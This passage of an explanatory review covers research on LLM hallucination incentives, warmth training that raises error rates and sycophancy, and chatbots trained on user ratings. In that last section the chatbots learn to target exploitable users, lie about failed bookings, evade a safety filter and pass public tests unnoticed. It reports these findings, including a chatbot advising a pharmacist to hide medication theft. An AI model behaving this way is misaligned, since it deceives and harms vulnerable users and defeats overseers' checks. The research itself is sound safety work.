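Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training texts. If a model gives the accepted texts too little total probability, multiplying each of their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the magnitude of the loss's slope under this adjustment equals δ. A model flexible enough to make the adjustment will therefore have a δ near zero once training settles at a minimum.

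A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape the bound. It would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would predict ordinary text terribly. Post-training can move a model away from calibration in this way, since the model no longer has to match the training text. Cleaning up the pretraining data or adding admissions of ignorance to it does not remove the problem, because the theorem already assumes perfect data and allows for such admissions.

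### Rare facts and the singleton rate

A base model's expected error rate depends on how many facts it never had a chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

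A model may well memorise a fact it has seen once. Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the insects in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training data are singletons, about a fifth of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

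For birthdays, the full bound is the singleton rate minus 2/364, δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least about 19% with a billion training examples. With a million, the sampling term is nearly 12 percentage points, and the minimum error rate falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so a much stronger bound is impossible in this setting.

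The setting is artificial because it assumes that facts follow no pattern, that knowing one fact doesn't help with another, and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Within those limits, it matches familiar experience. For example, country capitals appear often in training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

Other errors have different causes. Publications are usually listed in many places, such as personal pages and other papers' references, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be poorly suited to storing a catalogue. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, probably because it processes text in chunks rather than letters. A reasoning model from the same company, which spelled the word out first, counted them correctly.

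### Why exam-style grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being correct would average 0.3 points by giving it and zero by abstaining. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance is only 1%, so abstaining is never the best strategy under this scheme.

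Deducting points for errors changes that. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer, with "I don't know" still scoring zero. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Deduction for an error | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
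|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The September 2025 text lists a deduction of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as does the Nature version. With a deduction of 2, a model would gain by answering whenever it was more than 67% sure, which is below the stated threshold of 75%.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift. If the penalty is hidden, people can defend either a cautious model or a bold one as having judged it correctly. Stating the penalty means one model can do well at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains.

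Grading affects models through training and through selection. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the right-or-wrong mark is the reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that when developers train with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every response without the correct number gets zero, including "I don't know". By the formula for ideal training, this leaves the relative odds of a wrong answer and "I don't know" unchanged on any single question. The pressure to guess comes from learning across questions, because a general habit of answering is sometimes rewarded, while abstaining never is.

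Selection happens when developers use published scores to choose between models. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy. But when the prompt said that only correct answers would count and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower on the ordinary test only because it abstained.

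The same conflict appears when a developer tries to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked that model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise the model abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
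|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the check reduced the error rate by 30 percentage points and accuracy by 7 points. Most users would probably welcome that change, but it lowers the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard.

### Which ingredients does the harm need?

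The pretraining objective and some unlearnable facts are enough to cause errors in a base model. Those errors survive in a finished assistant only if post-training also fails to teach it to abstain, which depends partly on how answers are graded. Suppose an ideal model always maximises its expected score, and is 99% sure of well-known facts and 30% sure of rare ones.

| | Ordinary grading | Deduction of 3 for errors |
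|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 1% wrong | 1% wrong |
| Rare facts | 70% wrong | 0% wrong |

Ordinary grading causes no harm if the model knows the facts, nor do rare facts if the model has a reason to abstain. Together they produce errors on 70% of the questions. The two interact on both a percentage and a log-odds scale, because grading has no effect in one row and a very large effect in the other. Real models estimate their own confidence less accurately, so the contrast would be less extreme.

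The interaction is a theoretical result that no experiment has yet fully confirmed. Kalai and colleagues changed only the prompts and the answering procedure in their experiments, and did not train a model under both kinds of grading. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that changing the reward changes behaviour. Giving models moderate credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers across several models and datasets without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. A full test would also vary how often each fact appears in pretraining and check whether the reward matters mainly for rare facts.

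### Raters who prefer confident answers

Human raters may add to the pressure to give confident false answers. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters reward fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty, so training on their preferences teaches models to sound as if they know. If so, these preferences encourage a false answer to a single question more directly than exam-style grading does. Right-or-wrong marking gives a confident falsehood and "I don't know" the same score, whereas a rater who cannot check the facts may prefer the falsehood.

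DeVilling's argument is philosophical and relies on other people's measurements. For example, it cites an earlier finding that rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful but made them seem less helpful. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people relied too much on wrong answers that a model phrased confidently. But relying on an answer is different from preferring it to an honest admission of ignorance, and only a preference would affect the reward.

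Müller and colleagues' own study suggests that people can be more critical when asked to be. The 193 participants wrote prompts likely to provoke hallucinations, then rated the answers from −1 to 1 on factual accuracy and freedom from deceptive presentation, which users aren't asked about when they click a thumbs-up button. Factual accuracy averaged 0.34, while freedom from deceptive presentation averaged only 0.09.

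A preference for confidence can also distort answers that a model is right to give. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% sure of each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it states all 50 as plain fact, users cannot tell which ones to check. Changing how abstentions are scored would not fix this, because the problem is how the answers are worded.

### Objections

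Kalai and colleagues dispute some researchers' view that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which answers "I don't know" to everything else and so never states a falsehood. This is compatible with a proof, described by Müller and colleagues, that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, because under that proof any departure from the correct answer is a failure, including an honest refusal to guess. The lower bound on errors doesn't prove inevitability either, since it applies to calibrated base models and post-training can produce a model that isn't calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the theory, also says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

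*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that grading then increases that rate. This intermediate position fits the theory well if the baseline refers to models that have to answer.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more serious objection. It argues that language models have no mechanism for detecting that they lack grounds for an answer, so "I don't know" is just another phrase they learn to produce in certain contexts. If that is right, better grading could shift their behaviour somewhat but not solve the problem.

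The SimpleQA results are strong evidence against the claim in this form. When the prompt didn't tell GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When the prompt did tell it to guess, it answered almost all of them, and only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The questions it had declined were therefore mostly ones it would have got wrong. Whether or not this counts as knowing its own limits, the model is selective enough about when to answer for a penalty on wrong answers to work.

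But the signal is far from perfect. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models in the Nature study scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A consistency check also cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess whenever the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed remedy is also limited, because real users rarely state a penalty for errors. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise.

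### Error rates and scoring in 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a 3,000-question benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 earlier in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44. The company then removed the easiest questions, which lowered most models' scores. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

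Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong, and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Wrong answers therefore make up more than half of its non-correct responses, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. Their net scores imply that neither gets more than about 65% of the questions right in that configuration, so they must leave roughly a third or more without a full answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, so a low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is good.

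Abstention rates can change quickly, as Google's models show. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of its time, 54%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. The two versions of the benchmark use different questions, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. Developers can evidently teach models to abstain even though most public tests still reward guessing. This suggests that grading is a weaker obstacle than the theory implies, although developers may have been responding to the few tests that penalise errors.

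Of the major rankings, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of several benchmarks, has changed the most. It began to count hallucination in version 4, which gave 6.25% of the weight each to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and to avoiding hallucination. The current version, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, moves the balance back towards accuracy, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

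The current formula can also lower a model's score when it replaces abstentions with correct answers. The hallucination rate is the number of errors as a share of non-correct responses, so it rises if abstentions fall and errors stay the same. At Fable 5.2's present mix of answers, replacing one percentage point of abstentions with correct answers would slightly lower its combined score on these two components. The plain net score does not have this flaw.

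Most other benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave none. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' questions out of ten. Under its instructions, the model could score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found in September 2026 that four well-known tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, offered no credit for abstaining. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of very hard questions that makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, also counts only correct answers.

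The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for padding a good document with invented facts. But the benchmark doesn't reward a model for declining a task, so a doubtful attempt still scores at least as well as no attempt.

Refusing to answer can greatly lower a model's score on an ordinary test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted Claude Fable 5's refusals as failures on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th. The model had refused because of Anthropic's safety policies, not because it was unsure, but a right-or-wrong test would also count an honest "I don't know" as a failure.

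## Warmth training and users who are sad or mistaken

Many developers train their chatbots to sound warm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) tested whether this makes models less accurate, and whether the effect depends on what users say about themselves. Warm models made more mistakes on average, and the gap was widest when users said they were sad.

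The experiment tested one training pressure, warmth, under several conditions of use, such as the user's mood or false beliefs. It therefore cannot show how warmth training would interact with a second training pressure, such as a reward for thumbs-up ratings. But it measured every condition with and without warmth training, a comparison OpenAI never reported making for the changes in its April 2025 update.

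### Training data and tests

Ibrahim and colleagues started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled equally from six types of request, including factual, creative and technical ones, which gave 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in the voice of a close and supportive friend without changing its content or accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewrites and fine-tuned five models on the full set: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

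The researchers measured warmth with a score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small, old language model, to calculate how much more likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

The score is unreliable by itself. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that it matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, mainly because short neutral answers scored higher than empathetic ones. However, Ibrahim and colleagues also had the answers rated by people, who likewise found the retrained models warmer.

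The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Each question appeared alone and with an added statement, which expressed an emotion (happiness, sadness or anger), an attitude towards the model (closeness, deference or superiority), or high or low stakes. Every version appeared with and without a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. This produced about 440,000 answers.

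GPT-4o graded the answers and accepted any that contained the right information somewhere. On a sample of 235 answers, it agreed with one researcher 90% of the time and with another 86%. The scores exclude refusals, except on the disinformation questions, where refusals counted as correct. Excluding refusals may exaggerate the loss of accuracy for the two Llama models on medical questions. The original versions declined about 5% of these questions and the warm versions under 1%, so the warm versions were graded on some questions that the originals had declined.

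### How much accuracy fell

Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and question sets. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes how two versions of a model answered when asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version said that many people believed he had escaped, and that declassified American documents supported the idea.

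The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when they showed deference. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. It was 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion, and 6.8 when they did neither.

These figures have different baselines, although 7.43 and 6.8 both describe plain questions. The 7.43 and the figures for sadness and deference come from the regression. The 6.8 is a simple average across models and appears to give each question set equal weight, though the disinformation set is a quarter the size of the others. The 11-point figure comes from another regression, with a baseline of 7.6. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) compared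 11.9 with 6.8 and said that sadness had nearly doubled the gap. The Nature article compares 11.9 with 7.43, an increase of 60%.

The article's abstract also reports that warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 points higher, but that range applies to some models in some conditions. For GPT-4o, the gaps in the preprint range from 2.3 to 8.1 points when averaged over the four question sets.

### Does sadness compound the effect?

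Ibrahim and colleagues write that emotional cues compound the loss of accuracy. If so, warmth training should reduce accuracy more when a cue is present, and a higher starting error rate should not fully explain the difference. The preprint lists accuracy for each model and condition, so the claim can be checked in both percentage points and odds. The figures below are averages over the five models.

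| User's message | Original models wrong | Warm models wrong | Gap in points | Warmth multiplies odds of error by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 18.7% | 25.4% | 6.8 | 1.49 |
| Any emotion | 19.5% | 27.9% | 8.5 | 1.61 |
| Sadness | 19.3% | 30.6% | 11.3 | 1.85 |
| False belief | 23.5% | 32.1% | 8.6 | 1.54 |
| False belief and any emotion | 24.3% | 36.4% | 12.1 | 1.78 |
| False belief and sadness | 24.2% | 38.9% | 14.7 | 1.99 |

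"Compounding" is a fair word for the effect of sadness. Sad statements barely affected the original models, so a higher starting error rate cannot explain the wider gap. Similarly, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language* (2026) found that emotional additions to prompts changed accuracy by at most about 2%. The preprint's regression agrees with the table. Warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by 1.53 on plain questions and by 2.00 when the user was sad, an interaction contrast of 0.27 in log-odds (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.34). Deference also keeps its effect on this scale, with a multiplier of 1.41.

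The evidence is weaker for emotion in general than for sadness. The Nature article reports that emotional cues increased errors by 19.4%, but that figure is the growth in the error-rate gap between warmth-trained and original models, from 7.43 to 8.87 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from sadness. The preprint's log-odds figures for emotion in general are also inconsistent, since it lists an interaction of 0.15 but its totals imply 0.07.

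When users stated a false belief without expressing emotion, the gap between the warm and original models' error rates widened from 6.8 to 8.6 points, but the ratio between those rates barely changed. About 60% of the widening is what we would expect from applying the ratio for plain questions to a higher starting error rate. According to the study's summary, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm false beliefs. In the table, however, warmth training raises the error rate by 37% in relative terms when the user states a false belief and by 36% when the user states none. For unemotional users, this is therefore weak evidence that warmth training makes models yield to the user rather than make more errors in general.

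When a user states a false belief and also expresses an emotion, the higher starting rate explains only about a quarter of the wider gap. Adding an emotional statement did not change the effect of a false belief on the original models, which stayed at about 4.9 points, but it raised the effect on the warm models from 6.7 to 8.5 points.

The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Gap on plain questions | Gap when the user is sad |
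|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.25 | 12.96 |
| Llama-70B | 4.76 | 11.45 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.69 | 20.84 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.11 | 9.15 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 |

Sadness widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in two, whether the gap is measured in points or log-odds. If each model counts as one observation, the gap widened by an average of 4.6 points, with a standard error of 3.6. The regression's confidence interval is narrow because the data include many thousands of answers, and the regression assumes that sadness changes the effect of warmth training by the same amount in every model. The result is therefore convincing for Qwen and the two Llamas, but it is a poor basis for predicting a sixth model's behaviour.

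### Controls

Warmth training damaged the models only in some respects. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Refusal rates for harmful requests also hardly changed, though this may depend on the model and the attack. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warm rewriting weakened safety in some of the four small models they tested, and that training on different conversations reduced the problem.

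Answer length explains little of the effect. Warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original answers, and longer answers were slightly more accurate. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, the researchers had GPT-4o make the answers direct and unemotional, then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. Across conditions, these cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the rewritten set. If that means the warm set, any factual mistakes introduced by the first rewrite should also be in the cold answers, so those mistakes probably didn't cause the warm models' errors.

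Ibrahim and colleagues also tested asking for warmth in the system prompt, without training. The losses were generally smaller and less consistent. Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 10.3 when the user was sad and mistaken. Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions but lost 3.7 when the user was sad and mistaken. That reversal is an interaction on any of the usual scales. An evaluator who tested Llama-70B only on plain questions would have approved the prompt.

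### Warmth or fine-tuning in general?

The study did not train a model on the original, unrewritten answers. Shi and colleagues added this control in October 2026. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data at almost ten times the size and trained two versions of each of three small models (about 8 billion parameters), one on the original answers and one on warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, TriviaQA scores fell by 7 points and MedQA scores by 5 in both versions, while TruthfulQA scores fell by 7 points with the original answers and 6 with the warm ones. They conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, not warmth.

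This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on ShareGPT can harm small models whatever the tone, but it does not settle whether the same is true of larger ones. Shi and colleagues tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice, while the Nature study graded free text, and in that study only the smallest model got worse at multiple choice. The cold versions of Qwen-32B and GPT-4o also did about as well as the originals after training on the same conversations. However, a cold style may itself improve accuracy, as it did for Llama-70B, and this could hide a loss from fine-tuning. Training the larger models on the unrewritten answers would show whether fine-tuning alone makes them less accurate.

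In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests, with answers that were either all warm or in a tone suited to the topic. The all-warm models lost no more than 3 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA or MedQA. But their honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. With the adapted tone, two models' honesty scores fell by 8 and 6 points and the third's rose by 20. Uniform warmth therefore does seem to cause some harm of its own, though perhaps more to honesty under pressure than to factual knowledge.

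Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to the questions for two of the three model families. The added sentences did not consistently lower the warm models' scores more than the originals'. On TriviaQA, for instance, the warm Llama model's score fell by 5 points and the original's by 4, while the warm DeepSeek model's fell by 1 point and the original's by 4. This is another reason not to treat the sadness effect as general, though it isn't a direct replication because the training data and question formats differed.

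### Other kinds of warmth training, and newer models

The rewriting changed more than warmth. Its instructions asked for reassurance, validation of feelings, informal language and frequent use of "we", and any of these could have caused the errors. Validation is a likely cause, since a model that learns to validate feelings may also validate claims. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and the avoidance of contradiction occur together in human writing, so training a model towards one also moves it towards the other. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) offers some support. It reports that adjusting models' internal activity to reduce sycophancy also reduced warmth, even after the overlap between the sycophancy and warmth adjustments was removed mathematically.

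Companies also train differently, often with reinforcement learning, and some penalise sycophancy directly, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Shi and colleagues report one reinforcement learning run, in which a reward centred on empathy lowered a small model's TriviaQA score from 35% to 29% and its MASK honesty score from 26% to 20%. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that commercial training may balance warmth and accuracy better than theirs did, but they expect many makers of companion apps to keep using simple fine-tuning.

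Newer commercial models are still affected by emotional language. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) gave six of them the same facts about a premature decision, such as leaving a stable job on weak evidence, with and without emotional language. The emotional language made five of the six, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, more likely to encourage the user, while Claude Opus showed no significant change. The researchers did not vary the models' training, so the result cannot show whether warmth training was responsible.

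*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so the single-message tests in the Nature study could not have detected them. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made most of them more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved.

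## Training on user ratings when a few users can be exploited

In the warmth experiments, some models made more mistakes with sad users even though nobody had rewarded them for it. Training on user ratings can reward a model for treating some users worse, because people differ in what they approve of. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI used in its April 2025 update. The chatbots learned to encourage the self-destructive plans of the few users who rewarded encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice.

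### Four settings and a training loop

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which a chatbot could earn good ratings by behaving badly.

- Therapy: the user describes a temptation, such as drugs, gambling or theft, and wants to hear that giving in is fine.
- Booking: the user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always fails, which the chatbot can see and the user cannot.
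- Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

Language models simulated the users. One model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, and another rated each of the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10 as the user would.

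The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round of training, it typically held 160 conversations. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs to compare. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

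Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and endorsing extreme political views. It told one pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was more like borrowing, and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

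### When only 2% of users are exploitable

In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy because many people value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Exploitable users (the paper calls them "gameable") gave high ratings to encouragement, and the chatbot's notes described them as gullible or dependent on it. The others gave high ratings to good advice, and the notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating the other 98% properly.

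The way the loop selects examples may help explain why so few users were enough. With 2% of users exploitable, a batch of 160 conversations would include about three of them. If harmful answers to all three got top ratings, they would fill three of the ten places for approved examples, or 30%.

The chatbot also needs some way to recognise these users. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable, and a harmful answer gains *a* rating points with them and loses *b* points with anyone else. A chatbot that cannot tell the two groups apart gains on average only if 0.02*a* is greater than 0.98*b*, so *a* must be more than 49 times *b*. One that can tell them apart gains whenever *a* is above zero. In this idealised case, a few ratings that reward harmful answers have a large effect if the chatbot has information about the user and no effect otherwise, which is an interaction on any of the usual scales.

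The information that identifies exploitable users doesn't have to be about gullibility. In a follow-up experiment where exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to exploit the ones who liked red, and it learned faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful. When both groups started with identical notes and messages, the chatbot had to identify users from their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others, so when the cue is unreliable, the chatbot also harms some people who never rewarded harmful behaviour. Half of the users in these experiments were exploitable, so the results don't show whether a cue as arbitrary as a favourite colour would work if only 2% were.

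### Why an average hides the harm

Suppose a trained chatbot gives harmful answers to exploitable users 90% of the time and to everyone else 0.5% of the time.

| Users | Share of users | Harmful answers | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | 2% | 90% | 1.80 points |
| Everyone else | 98% | 0.5% | 0.49 points |
| All | 100% | | 2.29% |

A developer who accepts any rate of harmful answers below 5% would release this chatbot. Among a million users who each ask for advice once, 18,000 of the 20,000 exploitable ones would get a harmful answer. A chatbot that gave harmful answers at random in 2.3% of conversations would have the same overall rate, but no particular user would face such a high risk.

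Testing more conversations only measures the same average more precisely. If the test questions lack the cue that marks exploitable users, the measured rate is 0.5%, which may be no higher than before training. Reporting results separately for each group would reveal the problem, but only if the developer knows which groups to compare, and few would think to compare people who like red with people who like blue.

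Williams and colleagues ran their chatbots on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even the chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse than the original model. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference from the original.

Checking the chatbot's answers to the kinds of messages used in training worked better. A language model judge could recognise the harmful answers in the therapy and political settings, though it often missed the subtler ones about bookings and advice. Outside evaluators usually can't use this method because they don't have the training messages.

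### Safety data and filters

One obvious remedy is to keep training the model on safety data. Williams and colleagues mixed two public collections of safety preference data into every round, in some runs as up to 75% of the training examples. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the chatbots' scores on the public tests improved. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

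The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully out of the training data. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and combining the five-point scale with the bad examples did not add their advantages together.

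In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

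For therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to give clearly harmful answers from the borderline examples that remained. A filter that checks each example separately can therefore work as intended and still leave a harmful training set.

### Larger models did less harm in one setting and more in two

Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but did not systematically examine whether larger models are safer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined this question in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, using 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Yi families.

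They adapted the therapy, advice and political settings so that half of the users in each were exploitable. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again supplied the ratings. The researchers trained with GRPO, using five answers to each of 600 messages, and repeated every run three times. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored how far each answer encouraged harmful behaviour or, in the political setting, took the user's side. The main measure is the largest gap in this score between exploitable and other users at any point in training. This gap reflects targeting, so a model that harmed everyone equally would have a gap of zero.

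The correlations below compare how the models rank by size or capability with how they rank by this gap. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. The last row shows the share of variation in exploitable users' ratings that the harm score alone could explain.

| | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's role | Therapist | General assistant | General assistant |
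| Sign of an exploitable user | Traits listed in the notes | Message seeks validation | Opinion sounds fixed |
| Correlation of the gap with size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Correlation of the gap with capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Variation in ratings explained by harm | 5% | 29% | 65% |

Larger models targeted exploitable users less in the therapy setting and more in the other two. A developer who tested only the therapy setting would have concluded that larger models were safer.

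The therapy and advice results held up when Eshuijs and colleagues left out one model at a time. The political result is fragile, since leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation with model size from 0.72 for all 11 models to 0.12. The highest correlation they report from this check is 0.56. Such checks should normally give values both above and below the full result, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.

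The last row of the table may partly explain the reversal. In therapy, exploitable users also gave high ratings for harmless features, such as asking them questions, so a capable model could please them without encouraging the harmful behaviour. In politics, little except agreement raised the rating. But the figures cover only the answers the models wrote, so harm may explain little of the variation in therapy ratings only because few of the therapy answers were harmful.

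### The chatbot's role and the cues about users

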